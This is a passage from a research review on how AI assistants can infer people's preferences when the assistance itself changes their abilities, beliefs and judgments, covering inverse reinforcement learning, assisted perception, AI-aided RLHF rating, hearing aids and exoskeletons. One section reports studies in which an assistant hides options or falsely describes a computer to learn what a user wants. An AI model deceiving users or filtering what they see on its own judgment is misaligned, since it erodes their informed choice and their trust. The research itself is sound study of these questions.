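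In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give the first such method with a guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs when people choose imperfectly, as described by the Boltzmann model. In simulations with 100 random mazes to choose from, one version did as well after 20 demonstrations as an observer who took the mazes in turn did after 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A walker who wanders aimlessly when she can't reach a goal shows that all the other squares are worth the same to her. Similarly, an assistant could learn about a user's preferences from what she does on days when the exoskeleton is being repaired.

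These methods make the most sense when changing the environment is easy and observing people is hard, as in a laboratory where researchers can alter the friction on a robot's table. With an exoskeleton, observing the woman is easy, but giving her a new ability takes money and training, and she has to want it. An assistant will therefore mostly have to learn from whatever abilities she acquires for her own reasons.

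### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough. If the same reward function drives behaviour in both, and the environments differ sufficiently, the observer can recover it up to a constant. They state what counts as sufficient in a form that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For each action a, write the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ list where the action leads in each environment and I is the identity matrix. Stack the results for all the actions. The observer can recover the reward function if and only if

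rank = 2|S| − 1,

where |S| is the number of states. There are 2|S| unknowns, one value for each state in each environment, and the missing 1 is the constant that no behaviour can reveal.

Rolland and colleagues describe several experts who share a reward function, but they point out that the results also cover one person whose environment changes but whose reward function doesn't. The woman before and after she gets the exoskeleton is such a case. Both papers assume the same states and actions throughout, so "climb" is again on her list of actions from the start, but choosing it only takes her to the park until she has the exoskeleton.

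If she can choose to go home, go to the park or climb from any of the three places, the frame does not change enough to determine her preferences. The condition requires a rank of 5, but the matrix has a rank of only 4. The frame alters the result of one action, which ties the value of the mountain to that of the park but does not fix the value of home relative to them. She would make the same choices if she took extra pleasure in leaving home, as long as it was suitably offset when she stayed in or went back.

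We can infer more about what she wants if she cares only about where she is and not how she gets there, as the running example assumes. For this case, Rolland and colleagues give a condition that needs only one environment. The differences between where her actions lead must have rank |S| − 1, which is 2 here. The rank is 1 without the exoskeleton and 2 with it, so the exoskeleton does reveal what she wants, as long as she has no feelings about the exoskeleton itself.

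Adding one destination is a small change by the standards of this research. In Rolland and colleagues' tests, all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments met the condition, but random environments differ everywhere. On a grid of 100 squares, reducing how often a step went astray from 40% of the time to 20% was also enough. A frame that made the woman steadier wherever she walked might reveal more about her than one that only let her reach the mountain.

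### What stays hidden

Some preferences stay hidden however many environments the observer sees. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the world, such as the weather, changes regardless of what the person does. The woman may love sunshine for its own sake, but she can't make the sun come out, so that preference never affects her choices. If her assistant could arrange a trip to wherever the sun was shining, her bookings would start to show how much she cared about it.

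An assistant may not need to know, because it can still predict what she will do with the next tool if the remaining ambiguity doesn't affect that prediction. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for this as well. In one simulation, wind pushed a walker around a grid, so her full reward function was impossible to recover. After seeing walkers in four different wind patterns, the observer could still work out the best behaviour in a new one. In the exoskeleton example, the ambiguity about leaving home doesn't affect predictions about a frame with a more reliable motor, but it does affect predictions about one that sometimes carries her home when she tries to climb. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relaxes the goal further, to behaviour that is close to the best in each new environment, because exact agreement is unrealistic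 with limited data.

New abilities can also remove evidence of what people want. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) study people who choose between two actions without knowing which is correct, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. The probability at which she starts treating shows how she weighs a missed heart attack against unnecessary treatment. If she always knows the diagnosis, we can't infer this from her decisions, because any doctor would treat the sick patients and send the others home. Laidlaw and Russell don't discuss AI assistance, but it seems to follow that a perfect diagnostic tool would improve her decisions but make her values harder to infer.

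### Checking that the reward stayed the same

All of the results about two environments assume that the reward function stays fixed. Cao and colleagues' theorem provides a partial check on this assumption, because it allows for the possibility that no reward function fits the behaviour in both environments.

Without the frame, the lover of the outdoors goes to the park 2.7 times as often as she goes home. If her wants and her β stay the same, this ratio should hold once she has the frame, although she will do both less often. If the ratio changes, an assumption is wrong. But the ratio doesn't test the reward for the mountain, which the assistant has only just estimated from the same afternoons.

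A third capability state can test that estimate. Suppose her own frame breaks and she has to hire one at the park gate, so she can choose only between the park and the mountain. When she had all three options, she climbed 7.4 times as often as she went to the park, so she should now climb on 88% of afternoons. If she climbs on only half of them, no single reward function fits all three capability states. The same test works in general because each further environment adds one unknown for every state but one equation for every combination of state and action.

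A failed test doesn't show which assumption was wrong. Her wants or her β may have changed, or she may not have noticed that she can hire a frame at the gate that can manage the climb. The Boltzmann formula may also be wrong. If she thinks of the park and the mountain as two versions of an afternoon outdoors, the mountain will replace more trips to the park than evenings at home, even if her wants haven't changed. A cleaner check is to wait until she is without a frame again and compare her walks with those from before she had one. Her options are the same as before, so a different ratio points to a change in her. This check would still miss a new taste for heights, since she can't act on it without the frame.

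If her wants have changed, the available methods are limited. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that existing approaches to rewards that change either make restrictive assumptions about how they change or need to know in advance how many reward functions there were. It is a separate question what an assistant should do when its own help has changed what she wants.

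### People who are still finding out what they like

The woman's choices may also change because she is learning. Her first few climbs are partly experiments, and an assistant that treats them as settled choices will misread them.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) built a simple model of this in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round, the human says which machine she wants to play, the robot plays that machine or a different one, and the human sees the payout. The robot sees only her requests. The researchers simulated 50 rounds with four machines and five kinds of human learner, and trained a neural network to help each kind.

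Help that allowed for the human still learning reduced losses for four of the five learners, and the fifth already played almost perfectly. Chan and colleagues then trained a robot on the assumption that the human already knew the best machine and only made occasional slips. For four of the five learners, this robot's help was worse than no help. For three of the five, an observer who made the same assumption had a worse estimate of the payouts after five requests than before seeing any.

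Chan and colleagues also proved that the harm can be permanent. Suppose the robot always plays the machine the human has requested most often, and she always requests the one that has paid best so far. A few unlucky results early on can put her off the best machine. She then keeps requesting an inferior one, the robot keeps playing it, and neither learns that another machine pays better. An assistant that stopped offering the exoskeleton after two disappointing climbs could make the same error. In the model, the robot can avoid this by trying every machine from time to time, less and less often. When they let the robot decide in each round whether to play or to let the human play, it learned to try out the machines for her first, then watch what she chose, then play the best one itself.

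Good learners weren't always the easiest to help. Someone who stays with a machine after a win and switches after a loss never stops playing bad machines, but the robot can tell from each request whether the last play won. With the robot's help, this simple strategy fell 3.5 points short of perfect play, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided learner.

Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that a person who is still learning can reveal more about her preferences than one who has finished. If two buttons each deliver an apple or a banana at random, a person who knows this has no reason to prefer either, so her choices don't show which fruit she likes. A person who doesn't know it will tend to press the same button again after getting an apple if she likes apples, and switch if she doesn't. For a simulated walker on a grid, learning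 revealed more when the walker's choices were noisy (a β of 2) and less when they were reliable (a β of 10).

The observer has to account for her learning, though. Giles and Chan gave it 25 possible reward functions, so a random guess had a 4% chance of being right. After 181 walks by a learner, an observer that treated her behaviour as settled gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. An observer that modelled her learning, but with somewhat wrong details, often gave it 20% or more. The early walks were the most misleading, which supports the common approach of letting people practise before collecting data. With an exoskeleton, practice may take weeks, and the device's settings may drift in the meantime.

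All of these learners were simulated, and Chan and colleagues' robots sometimes did harm when trained for the wrong kind of learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues rely on weaker assumptions. If someone always picks the same option, any reward function that ranks it first fits her behaviour, so an observer can learn about the other options only if she occasionally chooses them. The guarantee they prove for estimating all of her rewards is weak for options she rarely picks. It takes effect only once she has tried every option, so after she gains a new ability, it doesn't hold again until she has tried the options that ability adds.

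### Options she had never thought of

Both the bandit and the identifiability theorems give the person a complete list of options at the start. If the woman has never heard of the path, though, she has no opinion of it, not even a mistaken one. Decision theorists call the discovery of such possibilities growing awareness, and the best-known rule for it comes from the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, who named it reverse Bayesianism in 2013. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it as

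π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F),

where π₀ and π₁ are a person's probabilities before and after the discovery, and E and F are any two events she already knew about. If she thought the park was twice as likely to be quiet as crowded, hearing about the path shouldn't change that ratio.

The rule is plausible when the discovery is unrelated to the old possibilities, but the two are often related. A popular path behind the park would bring walkers through the park, which is a good reason to expect crowds there. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue on such grounds that the rule is not a general requirement of rationality. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) raises a further difficulty, which is that someone else may have chosen what to reveal for their own reasons. If the woman hears about the path from a company that rents out exoskeletons, she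 should take that into account.

The same paper notes that a key axiom behind reverse Bayesianism is that attitudes to risk don't change as awareness grows. An assistant that keeps using its old estimates when a person gains a new ability makes a similar assumption about what the person wants. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) describes later versions of the theory that cover people who expect to discover things they can't yet name. For instance, the woman might want an exoskeleton because she suspects there are good walks she has never heard of.

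The assistant's own list may be incomplete too. Suppose it had only considered whether she prefers the park or home, and had reached 73% for the park when it found out about the mountain. If it applied the rule to its beliefs about her, it would keep the 73% and divide it between the possibility that she would love the mountain and the possibility that she would hate the height. Neither the rule nor her old walks determine how to divide it. The assistant could start from what other people who like parks think of mountains, ask her, or lend her the frame for an afternoon.

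## When the AI shapes what the person sees and how she judges

Lending the woman the frame for an afternoon won't reveal much about what she wants if she mistakenly believes the mountain path is closed. Unlike someone who never noticed the path, she has considered it and ruled it out, but for a reason unrelated to what she likes. An assistant could correct her, filter what she sees, or advise her on how to judge it. Each kind of help changes what her choices and opinions reveal.

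### Mistaken beliefs that look like preferences

Suppose she has the frame and the path is open, but she thinks there is only a 10% chance of that. If finding it closed is worth 0 to her, a lover of the outdoors expects 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 from setting out for the mountain. A homebody expects 0 whether or not it is open. She goes to the park:

P(park | outdoors) = e¹ / (e⁰ + e¹ + e^0.3) = 2.72 / 5.07 = 0.54

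P(park | homebody) = e¹ / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 2.72 / 11.11 = 0.245

P(outdoors | park) = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.245) = 69%.

An assistant that assumes she knows the path is open arrives at 32%, the same figure it would reach if it overestimated what she could do. If it then happens to mention that the path is open, a person who loves the outdoors will set out for the mountain on 84% of afternoons, up from 27%. The assistant could easily mistake this increase for a new liking for heights.

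The remedy is to infer beliefs and wants together. If the assistant thinks she is as likely to know about the path as to doubt it, then after seeing her walk to the park once, it puts the chance that she loves the outdoors at 57%. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a fuller version. Their model describes a person by her rewards, her beliefs, how much she favours the present, whether she foresees her own lapses, and how random her choices are. They use it to infer which combinations fit what she did.

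In one of their examples, a walker takes the long way round to a vegetarian café, passing a closed noodle shop. She may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed, or she may have been avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route because she knew it would tempt her. Her route suggests that she likes noodles a lot if she was confident the noodle shop was open, but it isn't evidence either way if she knew it was closed.

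When Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this walk, the people's three most plausible kinds of explanation matched the model's. In another test, a walker ate at the doughnut shop on two days out of three and took the long way to the café on the other. The model gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people thought she did. These results show that the model's inferences resemble people's, but not that those inferences are correct, because the walker was imaginary and had no real preferences to check against.

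People can also be wrong about what their own actions will do. A woman who thinks her new frame will topple on stairs avoids stairs, and an assistant may conclude that she dislikes them. To account for this, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, first give people tasks with known goals and search for the laws of motion under which the people's actions would have been nearly optimal. They then use those laws, rather than the real ones, to interpret what the same people do when the goal is unknown.

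One practice task isn't enough to identify the person's beliefs about what her actions do, because her behaviour would also fit the belief that every action leads to the goal. Several tasks with different goals rule this out. In a simulated grid world where the walker had false beliefs about how her moves worked, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards, while the two-stage method inferred the right ones. A method that estimated rewards and beliefs from the same behaviour did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

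Reddy and colleagues also tested the idea on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players acted as if gravity were weaker than it was, and the physical laws that best explained their play described a slower version of the game. The program then worked out where each player expected a key press to take the craft and fired whichever thruster would take it there. With this help, players made significantly more successful landings. Their agreement that the game did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

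Nobody could compare the beliefs the program had inferred with what the players really believed. The method also assumes that those beliefs stay the same, which is reasonable for someone who has practised with a set of controls and still finds them confusing, but less reasonable for someone with a new exoskeleton, who learns more about what it can do on every walk. If the assistant makes the exoskeleton behave as she expects, she has little reason to correct her expectations, so a different exoskeleton may surprise her.

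### Changing what a person sees

An assistant can also leave the controls alone and change the display. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, call their method assistive state estimation. The assistant first uses its own sensors to estimate the state of the world, such as how far a spacecraft is tilting. It then predicts what the user would come to believe after seeing each of the things it could show her. Finally, it shows her the one that should bring her beliefs closest to its own:

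õₜ = argmin over õ of D_KL( b(sₜ) ‖ b̂_H(sₜ | õ) ).

b(sₜ) is the assistant's probability for each possible state at time t, given everything it has observed. b̂_H(sₜ | õ) is its prediction of the user's probabilities if it shows her õ in addition to what she has already seen. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first, and is zero only when they match.

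The assistant needs a model of how the user forms beliefs, which it can learn from her mistakes. After each attempt at a task, it asks what she was trying to do and works out how someone with accurate beliefs would have done it. It then looks for a way of forming beliefs that would make her actions sensible. It has to know her goal during this training, but not when it helps her later, because then it only tries to give her an accurate picture of the world and leaves the decision to her.

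Twelve people tried the method on four tasks. In the first, they had to recognise a handwritten digit from an image that appeared one row of pixels at a time. They were far more accurate when the assistant chose the order of the rows than when the rows appeared from top to bottom, but only a little more accurate than when the order was random (74.2% against 71.7%). In the second, they drove a car in a video game whose picture kept freezing. They stayed on the road significantly more when the assistant replaced the frozen picture with a prediction of where the car was.

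The assistant had to learn the users' biases in the other two tasks. In one, people navigated a grid using messages about nearby objects, but their maps left out some of the objects. The assistant learned to stop mentioning those objects, and people reached their goals faster. The last task was a version of Lunar Lander with an on-screen tilt indicator that the assistant could rotate. Players tended to notice a tilt too late, so the assistant learned to exaggerate the tilt on the indicator by a different amount for each player. This made the indicator inaccurate, but players kept the craft significantly more level.

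In these last two tasks, the assistant had to learn from the unassisted rounds, so the assisted rounds always came later, and practice may explain some of the improvement. Reddy and colleagues think it explains little, since performance jumped as soon as the help began. They couldn't measure what the players believed, but they could measure the beliefs of simulated users, who had to find their way through a house using spoken descriptions. With the method, these users reached the goal every time instead of 73% of the time, and gave a much higher probability to their true location.

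The method assumes that the user keeps forming beliefs and acting on them in the same way after the assistant starts altering what she sees. Suppose a player reads every small tilt as half its true size, so the assistant shows 20 degrees when the craft is tilting by 10. If she gets better at reading the indicator, she will believe the 20 and correct too hard. The assistant retrains its model after each attempt, but it uses all her attempts together, as if she had not changed. Reddy and colleagues report that when users adapt, they tend to perform better.

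That may be true of landing a spacecraft, but it doesn't make preference inference safe. An assistant that still thinks she halves every tilt would assume she believes the tilt is 10 degrees. Seeing her correct hard, it might conclude that she is unusually nervous. To interpret her behaviour, it needs a record of both what it showed her and what was true, and an up-to-date idea of how she reads the display. In the earlier formula, altering the display changes E_k, the reward she expects from each option, so every new display setting is a new capability state.

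### When a well-meaning assistant hides things

The exaggerated indicator deceives the player about one number to give her a more accurate idea of her situation. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask when an assistant that wants exactly what the person wants would have a reason to do something like this. They use an assistance game in which the person and the assistant may each see only part of the state of the world. The assistant's action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effects and the same reward but given the person more information. One observation gives more information than another if someone could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it, without knowing the true state.

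In the simplest example given by Emmons and colleagues, a woman wants to install a program and lists the available versions. Only some of them work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones, but it can't tell her. It can only remove versions from the list. Its best strategy is to remove the ones that won't work, so that any version she picks will work. Each removal interferes with her observations because it hides an available version. They show that in a game like this, every optimal pair of strategies involves interference, even though she takes the list at face value.

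The assistant interferes because it knows something she doesn't. They prove that if she can observe everything it observes, there is always an optimal pair of strategies in which it never interferes. The same holds if it can send her unlimited messages, since it could then tell her which versions work. The result about messages assumes that they take no time or effort and are always understood, which isn't true of real messages.

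The result also depends on whether one looks at a single action or the whole strategy. If the woman knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that won't work, she learns more from the shortened list than she would have from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that every such game has an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant's, taken as a whole, doesn't interfere. Someone who later tries to learn her preferences from the version she installed still has to know about the filter, because she couldn't have chosen the versions it removed.

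A second reason to interfere is to find out what she wants. Suppose she has to choose between two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether a computer has a fast graphics processor and only a little about the brand of its main processor. Neither has a fast graphics processor, so if the assistant describes them honestly, her choice reveals only which brand she prefers. If the assistant falsely says that one of them has a fast graphics processor, her choice reveals what she cares about most, and the assistant can choose better computers for her in future. This is worth doing only if she picks the option she likes best at the time. If she and the assistant can send each other messages, they can do as well without deception. An assistant that makes hundreds of small decisions for someone may still have an incentive to deceive her, because asking about each one would be a nuisance.

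The third reason is that people make mistakes. In this example, the woman has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual page tells her which is better and by how much. A short summary tells her only which is better, so she values it at the average, 4. If β is 1, the Boltzmann formula gives

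full page: ½ × 1 × e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) + ½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + e⁰) = 3.86

summary: 4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁰) = 3.93.

She does slightly better with less information. With the full page, she picks the worse setting 27% of the time when the difference is small. The summary prevents most of these mistakes by making every choice look important. Emmons and colleagues prove that for any positive β there is a game in which the assistant must interfere for this reason, even though it knows nothing that she doesn't. The gain in the example depends on taking the formula literally, because the calculation leaves out how long the page is and how hard it is to read.

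The summary also hides how much she cares about each choice. With the full page, she chooses the better setting 73% of the time when little is at stake and 99.9% of the time when a lot is, so an observer could learn from her choices which cases matter to her. With the summary, she chooses the better setting 98% of the time in both cases.

### Ratings given with AI help

Companies train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare or grade answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters can't easily check long or technical answers, so researchers have begun giving them AI help, such as critiques and search results, and the ratings then depend partly on that help.

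In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and compared their answers with expert-quality labels for 1,918 sentences. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the raters. Leaving those sentences to the raters and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

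They then gave different groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on the hard sentences. Showing only the evidence, meaning the AI's search results and the quotations it had picked out, helped most. When the AI's verdict was right, raters who saw only this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unaided raters. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. Using majority votes from raters who saw only the evidence brought the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%.

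The benefit didn't last. In a later round, after the same pool of raters had had more practice, individuals without help were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences. The evidence no longer helped them on the hard ones, and the full output, with verdicts and confidence scores, made them significantly worse. Help that extends what a beginner can judge may hinder an experienced rater, so a record of how much a particular aid distorts someone's ratings goes out of date as she improves.

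People often defer to an AI even when they know it can be wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question a chatbot before answering, and they knew it was right most of the time. They got about 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the chatbot, which was still below the 75% they would have scored by copying its answers. Their average confidence in whichever answer the chatbot favoured rose from 53% to 81%.

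Half of the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, but it helped when the chatbot was wrong. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The first study's chatbot was GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. Better models are wrong less often, but this may make their remaining mistakes harder to catch. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier, more encouraging experiment and found that its participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the AI didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

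Many ratings are matters of opinion, so researchers can't check them against expert labels as they would facts. They can instead compare judgements made with and without AI help. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) showed crowdworkers an AI's suggestions for tasks with several reasonable answers. The workers were no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions, which changed the overall distribution of answers. When the researchers graded AI models against these AI-influenced answers, the models' scores rose significantly.

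An aid can also make people agree with each other. In a trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a scientific paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. That paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four ratings, the closer agreement could be chance. If it isn't, a reward model trained on the aided ratings would greatly underestimate how much people disagreed about the paper. The critique might have given the raters good reasons to agree, or it might have anchored all four.

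When a critique changes which of two answers a rater prefers, it may have pointed out something she cares about, or it may just have swayed her. (AI writing tools raise the same question when they shift people's attitudes.) We can't settle this by checking her unaided opinion, since the critique was meant to improve on it. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences, but that doesn't help us decide whether to believe her opinion from before the critique or the one from after.

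One way to measure how much an AI sways people's judgments is to give them help that is known to be wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts rated teaching videos on their own, then again with AI scores beside them. The researchers shifted some of the AI scores by at least two points and told the experts only that the assistant could be wrong and that they should "verify, don't copy". They chose cases where the experts' unaided ratings largely agreed. If an expert's rating follows a planted score, the AI has swayed her, because the score contains no information about the video. A company that collects preferences with AI help could plant errors in a small share of the AI's critiques and estimate how far its raters follow them.

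### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

The aids described so far influence ratings by accident, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues influenced them deliberately in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Every algorithm that learns from comparisons assumes something about how people make them. When people compare two clips of a vehicle in a delivery game, most algorithms assume that they prefer the clip in which it scores more points. An alternative is to assume that they prefer the clip in which it makes fewer mistakes. These assumptions can favor different clips because a better outcome doesn't always mean a better decision. Winning the lottery is better than losing, for example, but buying the ticket was a bad decision either way. An algorithm that makes the wrong assumption will learn the wrong rewards.

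Researchers usually respond by looking for a more realistic assumption. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people fit the assumption instead:

| Method | People per group | Fit to "more points" | Fit to "fewer mistakes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant score for each clip | 39 to 43 | Better | Better |
| Teach people to work it out themselves | 10 | Better | Better |
| Teach it in one game, then test in another | 10 | Better | No change |
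| Reword the question | 9 | Better | No significant change |

The last method replaced the question "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In most of the experiments, the algorithm also learned better rewards from the steered answers, though not when people had learned to count points and then rated clips from the same game. The influence was hard to control. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to steer people towards one assumption moved them significantly towards another.

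Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people expressed their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This is plausible in their experiments, because they taught everyone the game's scoring rules in advance, so everyone knew what counted as good. Outside a game, raters aren't given scoring rules. If a company rewords a question and the answers change, it can't easily tell whether people are expressing the same wants more clearly or have started to want something else.

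Steering also weakens a useful warning sign. When a person's choices don't fit any reward function, an assistant can tell that one of its assumptions is wrong. But if the assistant has taught her to choose the way it assumes, her choices may fit only because of the teaching.

### When old words become too coarse

Someone who has learned to separate good outcomes from good decisions will find "Which path do you prefer?" ambiguous. Her earlier answers weren't wrong, but they don't show which of the two she meant. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking about outcomes and decisions separately, since the two answers together reveal more than either alone. An assistant can do this from now on, but it can't separate the two judgments in answers it already has.

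Merging categories is easier than splitting them. Raters in the fact-checking study could call a sentence inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, or say that it needed no source, and Jain and colleagues later counted all four labels as "inaccurate". If a rater had known only the words "accurate" and "inaccurate", nobody could have sorted her "inaccurate" labels into those four categories. If she wanted an assistant to avoid "inaccurate" sentences and then learned the finer terms, she might find she objects to false statements but doesn't mind disputed ones.

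The same thing can happen to the woman on her walks. Suppose she has told the assistant that a quiet afternoon is worth 2 more to her than a busy one. It then gives her an earpiece that reports noise and crowds separately. In the park, the two have always risen and fallen together, so what she said fixes only their sum:

r(little noise) + r(few people) = 2.

The mountain is silent but popular. If she only cares about noise, its silence is worth the full 2 to her, and if she only cares about crowds, it is worth nothing. If she likes company, it is worth more than 2. Her old statement and every walk she has taken in the park fit all three cases. The assistant could keep the total and leave open how it divides between noise and crowds, much as reverse Bayesianism does with probabilities when someone discovers a new possibility. But the total may change too, because once she can tell the two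 apart, she may decide that what she enjoyed on the afternoons she called quiet was the birdsong.

The assistant can ask her again in the new terms, but it should keep her original words, since a later distinction may split their meaning differently. It also has to remember where the new terms came from. If the earpiece had reported noise and air quality instead, she would have learned to describe what makes an afternoon good in other terms, and she might now be telling the assistant that she had always wanted fresh air.

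## Wearable devices and brain-computer interfaces that learn from their users

When a wearer turns the volume up or down, a trainable hearing aid uses the change to learn what they like and shifts its default setting. Exoskeleton researchers let people tune the motors to their own taste, and some brain implants turn neural activity into the words a person is trying to say. All of these devices learn from people while changing how those people hear, walk or speak.

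### Where a hearing aid starts

Audiologists usually set a hearing aid's gain, the amount by which it amplifies sound, with a formula based on the person's hearing loss. Mueller, Hornsby and Weber (2008), in *Using Trainable Hearing Aids to Examine Real-World Preferred Gain*, tested whether the gain that a trainable aid learns depends on where it starts. They fitted 22 experienced users with aids that started either 6 decibels above or 6 decibels below the formula's target. The participants trained the aids with the volume control in daily life for 10 to 14 days, then repeated this from the other starting point.

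On average, people ended up with about 9 decibels more gain when they started from the high setting than when they started from the low one. The starting points were 12 decibels apart, so training closed only about a quarter of the gap. If the aids had been learning a fixed preference, each person would have ended up at about the same gain both times.

Several participants may have reached the highest or lowest gain the aid could learn, so Mueller and colleagues based most of their analysis on 12 of the 22. If someone turns the volume all the way down, we know she wants less, but not how much less. Excluding such people makes sense, but 12 is a small sample, and the size of the effect needs checking on current hearing aids.

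One possible explanation is that many volumes sound fine. Whitmer, Caswell-Midwinter and Naylor (2021), in *The effect of stimulus duration on preferences for gain adjustments*, note that people listening to brief sentences show consistent preferences only when the gain changes by much more than audiologists typically adjust it. Suppose a wearer is happy with any volume within a 9-decibel range. If her aid starts too loud, she turns it down until it reaches the top of that range, and if it starts too quiet, she turns it up until it reaches the bottom. Each time, the aid records the volume where she stopped as her favorite.

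Indifference is probably not the whole explanation, because the participants found the loudness more appropriate and were more satisfied with it when the aid had started at a low gain. They may have got used to the higher gain without liking it as much. An aid that only recorded turns of the volume control would treat both results as equally good.

Wong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics of Older Adults Seeking Hearing Aids for the First Time*, examined the records of 82,834 people in mainland China and found that 87.2% started below the prescribed gain. This can be sensible, because new users often prefer less gain than experienced ones and need time to get used to amplified sound, and the fitting software can raise the gain in steps. But an aid that learned from volume adjustments in those first weeks might keep the gain low for someone who would have liked more a few months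 later. Some starting settings may also reflect rushed testing more than the person's hearing. In 70% of the records, the test results were identical for both ears, and Wong and colleagues suspect that dispensers sometimes copied them from one ear to the other.

Researchers can avoid relying on a single starting point by playing a listener two hearing aid settings and asking which is better. According to *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification*, most studies that train hearing aids use this method because it is simple and demands little of the listener. Researchers also know which options the listener chose between. But a comparison that takes seconds can't show what someone will prefer after weeks of getting used to a setting.

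People don't always prefer the setting that helps most on a given measure. In *Hearing Aid Amplification Schemes Adjusted to Tinnitus Pitch*, a trial with people who had tinnitus (persistent ringing in the ears), only 9 of 18 participants preferred the setting that most reduced their tinnitus score, and 5 had no preference. The others weren't necessarily mistaken, since they also wanted to hear conversation.

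### Exoskeletons and a growing taste for help

Kim Ingraham and colleagues let people tune a powered ankle exoskeleton by touching points on a blank grid while they walked on a treadmill. One axis changed how hard the motor pushed and the other changed when, but the researchers didn't tell people this. The University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* reports that first-time users settled on a setting in about a minute and 45 seconds on average. Their height and weight, which experts commonly use to tune such devices, had no effect on what they chose.

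The 12 first-time exoskeleton users came to prefer more assistance as they gained experience, and the 12 experienced users preferred much more assistance than the first-time users did. Differences in who takes up exoskeletons could partly explain the gap between the groups, but not the change within the first-time users.

That change has several possible explanations. The new users may have learned that a strong push wouldn't knock them over, in which case their beliefs had changed. They may have become better at walking with the device, so that the same push helped them more. Or they may have come to like being pushed. In the first two cases, what they wanted from a walk could have stayed the same. A preferred torque is a means to comfortable walking, so an assistant should be built to relearn it as the wearer improves.

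In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 people a hip exoskeleton and a thumbstick that controlled four timings in the motor's cycle. None of them had walked with an exoskeleton's help before. They found a setting they liked in 10.9 minutes on average, typically after trying about 30 settings. With it, they used 16.6% less energy than when they wore the device without assistance. Because the device adds weight, Schäfer and colleagues estimate a smaller saving of 13.1% compared with not wearing it.

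The preferred timings differed between people by up to 22.5% of a stride, but moving any one timing by up to 8% of a stride in either direction did not significantly change the energy saving. Schäfer and colleagues suspect that people were also choosing for comfort. As with the hearing aids, people may also have stopped searching once they found something good enough. Each person tried only about half the range of timings that the group as a whole explored, and almost always changed one timing at a time.

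The participants also answered questions about how far they felt in control of their own movements. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average score was 0.80 without assistance and 0.49 with it, although they had chosen the settings themselves. An assistant couldn't infer from those choices that the energy saving was worth this loss to them, because the thumbstick controlled only the timing of the motor's push. The researchers had fixed its strength, so participants couldn't use the thumbstick to choose a weaker push or none.

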